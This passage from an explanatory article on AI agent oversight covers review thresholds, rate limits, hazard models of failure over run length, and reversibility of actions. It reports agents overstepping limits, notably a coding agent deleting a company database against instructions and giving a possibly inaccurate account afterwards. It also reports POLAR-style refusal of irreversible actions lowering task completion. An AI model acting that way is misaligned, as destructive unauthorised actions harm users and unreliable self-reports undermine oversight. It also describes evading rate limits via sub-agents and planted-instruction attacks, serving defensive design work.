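The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch a share *d*, and the errors they miss do not spread, the optimum becomes

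a* = (c − dh) / (2βh)

At a catch rate of 0.5, the share that should go unreviewed rises from 78% to 94% for the low-stakes agent and from 8% to 25% for the medium-stakes one. If missed errors can spread like any others, each $1 review would save at most 60 cents for the low-stakes agent, so the operator should review nothing. For the medium-stakes agent, each review would save at least $1, so the operator should review everything.

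The formula gives how many actions to review, but not which ones. Darapaneni and colleagues want a separate review share for each class of action, with full review wherever the law requires a person to decide. They acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so an operator can't yet look up *β* for a purchasing agent.

### When requests compete for one person's attention

So far *c* and *d* have been fixed numbers, but both depend on how many other requests the reviewer has. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, 42% got through. These results follow from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, not from measurements of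 real people. Still, they show how lowering a threshold can let more dangerous actions through, since the extra requests make the reviewer less reliable on every request that follows. Turan suggests that future systems escalate actions according to the expected benefit of review, given how much attention the reviewer has left.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) examines the cost of review. In its model, an agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for an order. It can search past records, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. The model covers missing information rather than harmful actions, and it assumes that the manager's answers are always right.

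For a single task with no other work left, Wang and colleagues proved that the best policy is a pair of thresholds on the number of failed searches. One determines when the agent asks. The other determines when it stops searching while it waits for an answer. After *k* failures, an agent that has already asked should search again while the manager is unavailable if

qₖ × (r + w/m) > s

Here *qₖ* is the chance that the next search succeeds, *s* is the cost of a search, *r* is the cost of the manager's time to answer, *w* is the cost of each period of delay, and *m* is the chance that the manager is available in a given period. A successful search means the manager doesn't have to answer, and it avoids an average wait of 1/*m* periods.

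In the worked example, *r* and *w* are both 1, *m* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.1, so another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. That falls to 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five, so a waiting agent should stop searching after the fifth failure. When the agent should ask the manager depends on the cost of interrupting them. If that cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately. If it is 3, the agent should search once before asking, and if it is 60, the agent should ask only after six failed searches.

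Any log can record the number of failed searches. This count works as a threshold here because each failure makes the next search less likely to succeed, so the count ranks the agent's situations in the right order.

The count alone is not enough to decide when to ask if the agent has other work, because an agent that can work while it waits may do better to ask sooner. In one of the paper's examples, adding one unit of work raises the manager's probability of having to answer from 50% to 75%.

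Choosing which question to answer first is harder when several agents share one manager, because the best choice can depend on what else is waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example in which task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't there. If only these two are waiting, the manager should answer A first, at a total expected cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If task C is also waiting, which is less urgent still and which only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first, at a cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C.

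A and B are the same in both cases, so no score calculated from each task alone could rank them correctly in both. Even a perfect estimate of each action's expected harm would have this problem, because the cost of one review includes the delay to everything behind it in the queue. Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, it reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

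## Action rate and run length: how much an agent does between checks

Action rate is the closest thing an AI agent has to ground speed. When something goes wrong, the number of actions the agent completes before a person can stop it is

N = r × (tₙ + tₛ)

Here *r* is the action rate, *tₙ* is the time the person needs to notice the problem, and *tₛ* is the time they then need to stop the agent. If noticing and stopping together take 90 seconds, an agent that takes two actions a second completes 180 actions before it is stopped, while one that acts every ten seconds completes nine.

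At two actions a second, the office agent would finish all 223 of its actions in under two minutes. If it misread the manager's instructions at the start, it would take 180 actions before the manager could step in. At one action every ten seconds, the job would take 37 minutes, and the manager could stop it with 214 actions to go.

Software can stop an agent by blocking its next action, so an agent has almost no braking distance, unlike a robot. *N* therefore grows in proportion to the rate, not to its square. Reaction time is the bigger problem. A tractor operator on foot might need 1.5 seconds to react, but a manager who reads the agent's log once an hour could take an hour to notice, and even the slow agent completes 360 actions in that time.

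The formula also gives a maximum action rate. If a manager is willing to repair at most 20 actions and needs 90 seconds to stop the agent, the agent should take no more than one action every 4.5 seconds. If the manager goes to lunch for 45 minutes, the same tolerance allows only one action every 135 seconds. The right speed depends on how closely someone is watching, as it does under the farm rule.

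### How a rate limit works

Software often enforces a rate limit with a "token bucket", which works like this:

1. The bucket starts full, with 10 tokens for example.
2. The software adds tokens at a steady rate, such as one every ten seconds, but never more than the bucket can hold.
3. Each action uses up one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the action has to wait for the next token, or the software refuses it.

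In any period of *T* seconds, a bucket that holds *b* tokens and gains *r* per second lets through at most *b* + *rT* actions. In this example that is 19 actions in 90 seconds, about twice what the refill rate alone would allow. The stored tokens let the agent work in short bursts, such as opening ten emails in a row, without waiting. The office agent would still need about 36 minutes for its 223 actions. That delay hardly matters for filing invoices overnight, but the same limit would remove much of the reason for using an agent to write software.

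Many agents can get around the limit by splitting a job among sub-agents, which are copies that work in parallel. If each copy has its own bucket, 20 of them can take 380 actions in 90 seconds without any copy breaking the limit. A single shared bucket would hold the total to 19 for any number of copies, but they would then spend most of their time waiting for tokens. The bucket also has to belong to something the agent can't multiply, such as the company's email account.

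Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one action. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted that many files from a developer's machine. At about 466 files a second, a developer who took 90 seconds to stop it would have saved only about 6,000 of them. A limit of one deletion every ten seconds would have saved nearly all of them, but only if the software counted each file as a deletion. A single command can delete an entire folder, and a token bucket that removes one token per command would let it through. Removing one token per file would fix this, but the software would have to work out how many files a command affects before running it.

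### What the stock market learned from Knight Capital

Automated trading systems have for years acted faster than people can follow. On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital received 212 small orders from its retail customers. Its automated router split such orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the router sent millions of orders over 45 minutes and obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks.

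Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that this happened because a technician failed to copy new code to one of the router's servers and nobody checked. The old code on that server had once stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled, but Knight had moved that feature and never retested the code. Knight lost over $460 million. Courthouse News, quoting the regulator's order, reported that the firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

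The router averaged about 1,500 executions a second, with an average loss of about $115 each. A reviewer looking at any single execution would have had little reason to stop it. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the router after 90 seconds would have limited the loss to about $15 million.

High volume is normal for a brokerage, so the rate alone might not have looked alarming. The ratio of work done to work requested was a much clearer sign. Knight made about 19,000 executions for each customer order, and a working count of shares bought against shares ordered would have caught the fault on the first order. Software could also stop the office agent if it sends 300 replies to 25 messages, however fast it sends them.

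The SEC had already adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", in 2010. It requires brokers to have controls on the orders they send. According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, these controls must address, among other things, erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset limits on total credit and capital. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges under the rule, the first time the agency had enforced it. One lesson of the case in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that firms need controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

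Exchanges have their own controls, which act on prices. Under rules that US exchanges introduced in 2013, most large stocks can't normally trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a stock stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. The whole market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, pauses again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. The whole market paused four times in March 2020.

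| Market control | What it limits | Possible equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size checks | The damage from one bad order | A cap on a single purchase |
| Duplicate check | Repetition of the same order | A block on sending the same email twice |
| Credit and capital thresholds | Total exposure across all orders | A budget for the whole job |
| Automatic halt of one system | How long a faulty system keeps running | Suspension when the agent's work far exceeds the request |
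| Pause in one stock | How far a price moves before people can react | A pause after unusual changes to one folder or account |
| Market-wide halt | How far the whole market falls before people can react | Suspension of all of a firm's agents |

These controls limit how much damage can build up and then stop the system automatically, without slowing trading to a speed that people can follow. The automatic stop removes human reaction time from the formula. If Knight's positions had grown evenly, a $100 million limit on their total size would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds, before a person who needed 90 seconds could have acted.

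### When one action is the whole accident

Knight's loss took millions of executions, but an agent can do serious damage with one action. During a routine task in April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. Rental companies lost access to bookings and customer records, and PocketOS recovered the data two days later.

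According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent wrote afterwards that it had deleted a database volume, the storage that held the data, to "fix" a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it had instructions not to take destructive actions without permission. This is Crane's account, and an agent's explanation of its own behavior may not be accurate. Crane blamed Cursor and the Claude model, among others, while *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that much of the internet blamed Crane.

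A rate limit would not have helped in either case. Even the strictest token bucket lets one action through, and deleting a volume is one action. The intervention formula gives the number of actions a person is too late to stop, but the harm also depends on what those actions are. Slowing an agent down works well against small, repeated errors, as at Knight, but someone or something has to block a single destructive command before it starts.

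### Run length and the chance of failure

A slow agent can also do a lot of damage if nobody checks its work for long enough. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a small office vending machine. Over a month, the agent repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and lost money. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, an improved version lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A vending machine makes too few sales to trigger a rate limit, but a person who checked the accounts every evening could have noticed the below-cost sales on the first day.

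Run length, the time between human checks, limits how long such a mistake can continue. If the mistake starts at a random moment, the next check comes half a run length later on average. An agent that acts every ten seconds and is checked every hour therefore takes an average of 180 actions between the start of a mistake and the next check. The agent that acts twice a second also takes 180 actions in the 90 seconds needed to stop it.

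To choose a run length, an operator needs to know how quickly the risk of failure grows. The best-known data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and measures their "time horizons". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would take, not the time the agent takes.

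Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls as tasks get longer. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, as if the task were a long chain of small steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole. The probability of completing a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = exp(−λt)

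where λ is the constant hazard rate. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, ln 2/λ.

If the operator will tolerate a failure chance of ε between checks, they can set exp(−λt) equal to 1 − ε and solve for *t*:

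t = −ln(1 − ε)/λ

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That makes λ about 0.0257 per hour, so an operator who tolerates a 1% chance of failure should check after about 23 minutes of skilled-human work. An agent that works 12 times as fast as a human expert would do that much work in about two minutes.

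A 27-hour task would need 69 of these checks. They improve the chance of success only if reviewers find and repair failures. If the agent has a 99% chance of success in each of the 69 intervals, its chance of finishing the task correctly is 50% without repairs and about 71% if reviewers repair half of the failures.

The formula also leaves open how large ε should be. One way to choose it is to compare the cost of checking with the cost of letting a failed run continue. Suppose a check costs *c* and always finds a failure, and each further hour of work after a failure costs *w*. For small failure chances, the average cost per hour with checks every *T* hours is about

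c/T + λwT/2

The first term is the cost of the checks. The second is the failure rate times the average cost of work done between a failure and the next check. The total is lowest at

T = √(2c/(λw))

If a check costs $1 and each wasted hour costs $40, the best interval is about 84 minutes, and the agent has a 3.5% chance of failing between checks. If a failed agent instead does $4,000 of damage an hour, 100 times as much, the interval shrinks only tenfold, to about eight minutes. The best interval therefore depends on the costs as much as on λ.

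### Is the hazard constant?

Ord's first evidence for the constant-hazard model was that it fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by fitting a Weibull curve to METR's data. This adds a shape parameter, *k*, to the constant-hazard model:

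S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The parameter *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls over time if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found *k* to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result and withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He put the typical *k* at about 0.6.

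The change greatly affects how often to check an agent. Using the 27-hour horizon, the table gives the run length, in skilled-human time, for each tolerated chance of failure.

| Tolerated failure chance | Constant hazard | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 10% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 5% | 2 hours | 21 minutes |
| 1% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2.3 minutes | 1.8 seconds |

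The curves are constructed to agree at 50%, but they differ by a factor of 17 at 1%. METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve. Hamilton found that each fit better for seven models, and he estimated that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord calculated that the 99% horizon is 20 times longer under METR's curve and called such horizons "deeply uncertain".

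A falling hazard would also let an operator check less often as a run goes on. With *k* = 0.6, an agent that has got through the first 1.4 minutes without failing is less likely to fail in the next 1.4. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of failure in each interval could check after about 1.4, 4.4, 8.7 and 14 minutes.

But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curves are not enough to establish that the hazard falls during a task. Suppose half of all jobs are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and the other half are easy, with a 10% chance. The average success rate is then 70% for one-hour jobs, 53% for two-hour jobs and 43% for three-hour jobs. If all jobs had the same constant hazard, a 70% success rate at one hour would fall to 49% at two and 34% at three. The average falls more slowly than that, even though each job's hazard is constant, because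 the long jobs that succeed are mostly easy ones. Zhao proved that, within a standard model of such differences between tasks, a fitted *k* of 0.6 is compatible with any true value from 0.6 upwards, including values for which the hazard rises.

Zhao then tested performance within a single task by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, carry out chains of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. In the pilot, each of 100 chains had two versions, one that stopped at step 24 and one that continued to step 48, and the model tried each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96. Most of Qwen3-8B's drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions.

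In the longer chains, failures also came faster in the second half. If they hadn't, the share of runs that finished all 48 steps would have been at least 49.5 percentage points higher. These are small models on an artificial task, so the result may not carry over to leading agents on office work. However, Zhao also cites an anonymous paper that used repeated runs of METR's tasks to correct for differences in difficulty and found values of *k* above 1. That correction assumes short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty.

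If early steps get harder when they are part of a longer job, the 23-minute figure is too high for the start of a 27-hour task. In that case, giving the agent short, separate assignments might work better than pausing a long one for checks.

Operators can check their own records for a rising hazard. By Zhao's reasoning, if 90% of long runs are still correct after 30 minutes, at least 81% should still be correct after an hour, unless failures speed up on some jobs. This holds for any mix of easy and hard jobs, given enough runs to rule out chance.

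The horizon is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that errors in the human task times might make leading models' 50% horizons about 30% too long, though anything from 0% to 60% was possible. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the 27-hour horizon, that would move the 23-minute check to anywhere from 10 to 54 minutes.

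Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly rose as the time a task takes a person increased from 2 to 30 minutes. If the same is true of an operator's jobs, cutting the assignments from 23 minutes to five would take much more of the reviewer's time but might barely reduce the chance that each one fails.

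### Failing a task and causing harm

Even a perfect estimate of λ would describe how often agents fail at tasks, not how often they cause harm. An agent that writes a buggy program fails METR's test but harms nobody if a person finds the bug before using the program. An agent can also cause harm while succeeding at its task. The office agent might file every invoice correctly but delete the only signed copy of a contract to make room.

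The tests also leave out much of what makes real work dangerous. Ord notes that the original tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and put few limits on resources. An agent taking these tests could not mislead a customer or send a confidential price list to a rival firm.

If one failure in 1,000 caused harm and successful runs never did, an agent could run for about 390 hours, instead of 23 minutes, before the chance of harm reached 1%. That time would be shorter if successful runs also caused harm. To calculate it, an operator would need records of harmful incidents per hour of work, and task horizons can't replace those records.

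### How the two measures compare with speed

Software can easily count actions and time a run, as long as everyone agrees on what an action is. The time a skilled human would need for the same work is harder to measure, because nobody has timed experts answering a particular firm's email. A manager setting a 23-minute limit in human time would have to guess how long the email should take an expert. A limit in clock time avoids this guess, but it allows more work each time a faster model comes out.

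Action rate and run length both affect how much an agent does before someone intervenes. But slowing a tractor also makes a collision less severe, while slowing an agent doesn't make a deleted database any less serious. Shorter runs have the same weakness, because a check after 23 minutes comes too late to prevent a deletion in the first nine seconds.

A token bucket can easily cap an agent's action rate, and a timer can easily cap its run length. Neither depends on anyone paying attention. However, an agent that runs out of time halfway through a job may have paid a supplier without recording the payment.

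An agent could also lower its count without trying to deceive anyone, because changing 500 files with one script is quicker than using 500 separate commands. Putting the counter in the systems the agent acts on, as robot designers put monitors outside the robot, would help, since the shared drive can count every file that changes. But the drive would still count the loss of the only signed contract as one file, the same as any other.

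## Reversibility: whether an action can be undone

Deleting the only signed contract does little harm if the shared drive keeps deleted files for 30 days and the manager looks for it in time. Whether someone can undo an action comes down to three questions:

1. What state can they get back to? Recovering the contract from the drive restores it exactly, while cancelling a mistaken order for a fee leaves the firm slightly worse off.
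2. What does it cost? This includes staff time and whatever the firm loses while it waits.
3. How long do they have? After 30 days, the contract is gone.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, the person or agent must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the change. Their scale has five classes, each with a suggested form of oversight. The table applies the scale to the office agent.

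| Class | Example | Suggested oversight |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading an invoice | Act freely |
| Restorable | Moving an invoice to another folder | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable (a further action comes close enough, at a limited and known cost) | Placing an order that the supplier will cancel for $15 | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover (needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort) | Removing a colleague's access to the drive | Ask every time |
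| Irreversible | Sending a confidential price list to the wrong firm | Never act without a person's authorization |

The classes rank actions by how well someone can repair their effects, not by how much harm they do. A non-refundable $3 purchase is irreversible but does little harm, while a deletion that someone can reverse may still stop a business for a day.

### The same deletion, with and without an undo

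A coding agent took nine seconds to delete PocketOS's database, which was stored with the cloud provider Railway. According to Railway's Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume if they made it through the company's dashboard. The agent used the API, the interface for other programs, where the same deletion took effect immediately. A Railway employee gave the same explanation in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13.

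According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), PocketOS's founder said the company's backups were on the same volume as its live data, so one call deleted both. Railway eventually recovered the data. On May 1, it announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours (Railway, 2026). The command stayed the same, but customers could now count on being able to undo it.

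Reversibility therefore depends on both an action and its surroundings. Waghmare and Sufi found the same for closing a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The test setups differed, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference. Still, a single reversibility label for "close tab" will be wrong for some users.

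### What an unreliable undo is worth

Suppose a mistake would cost *L* if nobody could undo it. If undo succeeds with probability *u*, and a successful restoration costs *R*, the effective loss is

u × R + (1 − u) × L

For a database worth $100,000 that costs $500 to restore, with a 98% chance of success, this is

0.98 × $500 + 0.02 × $100,000 = $490 + $2,000 = $2,490

The effective loss replaces *L* in the rule for deciding whether to review an action. If a review costs $1 and catches half of harmful actions, irreversible deletions are worth reviewing when more than one in 50,000 is a mistake. Deletions with the undo are worth reviewing only when more than about one in 1,245 is a mistake.

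About 80% of the remaining loss comes from the 2% of cases where the undo fails. Making restoration free would save $490, but raising the undo's success rate, *u*, from 98% to 99.9% would save about $1,890. Operators should therefore put reliability ahead of speed, though reliability is hard to prove. A firm would need 149 successful test restorations in a row to be 95% confident that *u* is at least 98%.

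The time limit matters even more, because someone has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone. Suppose the firm can restore a deleted volume for 48 hours, but the manager checks only once a week and nobody else would notice. A deletion at a random moment then has a two-in-seven chance of being noticed in time, which reduces *u* from 98% to 28% and raises the effective loss to $72,140. An agent's run length therefore has to be shorter than the time in which people can undo its actions.

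### Earlier measures of side effects

Researchers were trying to measure reversibility before language models could use tools. In classical AI planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the original state (Kang, Cho and colleagues, *POLAR*, 2026). Reinforcement learning researchers, who train agents with rewards, used this idea to discourage side effects such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. They reduced the agent's reward if it could no longer return to the starting state.

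Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out two flaws. The penalty was the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. It also gave the agent a reason to prevent irreversible events that were none of its business, such as a diner eating sushi. To fix the second flaw, they compared the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its last step. For the first, they proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of access to every possible state:

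d = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states, *sₜ* is the current state, *s′* is the comparison state, and R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*, from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent can break any of 100 vases but can't mend them. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and almost 1 for all 100.

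Attainable utility, a later measure, replaces states with a set of other goals and penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue them. If each vase has its own goal, breaking 100 vases is penalized 100 times as much as breaking one. Two reviews, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) and *Low impact agency* (2023), treat both measures as versions of one formula.

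*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three practical problems with attainable utility. Designers have to calculate the best result the agent could achieve for each extra goal, they have no principled way to set the size of the penalty, and they get no guarantee about how often harm will occur. The paper's own version uses several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, to score each proposed action. The penalty depends on how far these scores differ from those for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Software raises the weight of the penalty after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a safe one. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of harm closely matched the chosen target. But the method's guarantee covers a long-run average, and the weight rises only after harm has occurred, so it offers little protection against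 a first mistake that can't be undone, such as deleting the company's database.

### How software can find out

Unlike action rate, reversibility cannot be measured from a log. The simplest alternative is for a tool's developer to label the tool. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, has four labels called hints, which the project explains in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

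| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed answer if there is no label |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| Destructive | If the tool changes things, can it destroy something instead of only adding to it? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Can software safely repeat the same call? | No |
| Open-world | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, but many tools come without labels and some agent software doesn't apply the defaults strictly. Labels can also be wrong, so a tool labeled read-only may delete files. The protocol therefore requires software to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how software could use a label it can't trust. The project's answer is that labels can help decide when to ask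 for confirmation, but anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or an isolated environment.

Even accurate hints don't record whether an undo exists. Deleting a file twice does no more damage than deleting it once, so a deletion tool can correctly carry the idempotent hint and still be irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their five classes and compared the results with their own registry. The classifications differed for 118 tools. For 61 of them, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. It would need approval for 20 tools only under the registry and for 41 only under the hints.

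The registry's ratings aren't a reliable standard either, because they are drafts that the researchers produced with AI help. Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and the resulting ratings matched the registry's for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. The sample overrepresented the less common classes, so agreement across the whole registry may be higher.

One label per tool is also too coarse when the same tool can read a database or erase it. Waghmare and Sufi add rules that depend on the exact request. These rules need care because a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can still call a function that changes data.

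A language model can instead judge each action in context. It may misread what a tool does, and Kang and colleagues object that its allow-or-block verdict has no structure for an auditor to check. Their alternative, POLAR, relies on a person to write down in advance which actions undo which others and how much each undo loses. Before the agent changes anything, the software looks for a sequence of undo steps that would work in the database's current state. It scores each step from 0 to 1, gives the sequence its lowest step score, and refuses the action if that score is below 0.80.

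Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but the two that had done best without POLAR got worse. One of them fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented. But they suggest that refusing whatever looks irreversible can keep an agent from completing tasks, since the customer may want an irreversible action.

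Developers can also test an agent in trial runs before deploying it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the real tools, so an agent's risky habits can show up without real consequences. But a simulation of Railway would not have shown that the backups disappear with the volume unless the language model had that information.

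### Making more actions reversible

Engineers can also change an agent's environment so that more of its actions can be undone. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot of a file, setting or database before any action that could destroy it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its environment and keeps a record of earlier attempts, so the agent can return to a checkpoint and try something else.

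Restoring a snapshot can destroy work that someone did after the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi simulated this with text files that a person edited after the agent did. Restoring the whole file erased the person's work every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the person's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, the merge left the file for someone to fix by hand.

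Rewinding an agent can also make it repeat an action. If the office agent goes back to a checkpoint from before it paid a supplier, it may pay the supplier again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that recovery systems can avoid this by recording which outside effects have already happened. Recovery is harder when several agents work on the same data, because undoing one agent's work may require changes to another's.

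Staged execution avoids some of these problems by keeping changes provisional. On Railway's dashboard, users can collect changes, inspect them together and discard any they don't want before the rest take effect. The office agent could similarly put its 15 suspected duplicates in a holding folder, and the manager could check them all at once instead of answering 15 requests.

Delay can keep an action reversible for longer if it becomes irreversible only once it leaves the firm. An outbox that holds every email for ten minutes makes sending reversible for that long, though this helps only if someone might look at the outbox in that time. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, recommend arranging work so that irreversible steps come last. When a user changes the instructions partway through a job, their software goes back to just before the first action that conflicts with the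 new instructions and has no exact undo. In 1,008 simulated runs, the results were about as good as those from starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

The number of approvals that snapshots would save depends on the agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, where it would have required approval 1,904 times. Adding snapshots of private files reduced that to 1,903, because only one action in those runs was a file edit that a snapshot could fully reverse. Snapshots might save many more approvals for a coding agent that spends all day editing private files.

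### Effects that a backup cannot reach

If the office agent emails the confidential price list to a rival, the firm still has its own copy, but the list is no longer secret, and restoring a backup cannot change that. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same point about software, where reverting a file does not retract a version that the company has already released. The paper recommends describing an undo by the consequences it reverses, not by the command.

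Messages to other people are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about how to do it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives deleting a sent Slack message as an example of an undo. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call intentional delivery to an outsider irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later. Each could be right about different messages. If the office agent gives a supplier the wrong delivery date, a correction an hour later probably fixes the problem, but if it sends a price list to a rival, a correction can't take back what the rival has learned. The class depends on what the message contains and what the recipient has done with it, which a label on the "send email" tool can't capture.

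Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result. Suppose the drive keeps the last ten versions of each file and the agent edits the contract eleven times. Anyone can undo the latest edit, but the eleventh edit removes the original from the history. Similarly, POLAR's weakest-step score would not reflect how the chance of a full undo falls as a sequence gets longer. If each of ten undo steps independently has a 90% chance of working, the weakest step has a 90% chance, but the chance that all ten work is about 35%.

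A series of steps can have an irreversible effect even when each step appears only to read data. For example, if an agent reads a price list and then visits a web page whose address contains the prices, the owner of the page now has the list. Waghmare and Sufi therefore track the whole session. Once an agent has read data, their software treats any action that could carry data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

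The test used recorded attacks in which planted instructions had misled an agent. In the 29 successful attacks with an identifiable harmful action, the session rule would have required approval every time. A simpler rule that required approval before every change would have applied in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web visits as a possible way to send data out. The session rule added only nine requests across the 1,209 ordinary runs. The recordings all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody tested how people would have answered the requests.

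### Is review afterwards enough?

When an action cannot be repaired, reviewing it afterwards can only help prevent the next mistake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* concludes that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should need beforehand. *AI Agents Under EU Law* would require a way to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt or an undo function, where review afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk.

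Patil and colleagues reply that people often judge an agent's work better once they can see the result. For example, a mistake that is hard to find by reading code may be obvious in the result. They therefore propose letting agents act first and giving people a way to undo any actions they don't like.

The restoration example shows when this is a good trade. Catching a mistake beforehand saves the full $100,000. If undo works 98% of the time once someone has found the mistake, catching it afterwards saves an average of

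0.98 × ($100,000 − $500) = $97,510

If undo almost always works, review afterwards prevents more harm when it catches 52% of mistakes and approval beforehand catches 50%. If undo works only half of the time, review afterwards has to catch about twice as many mistakes as approval beforehand to prevent the same amount of harm.

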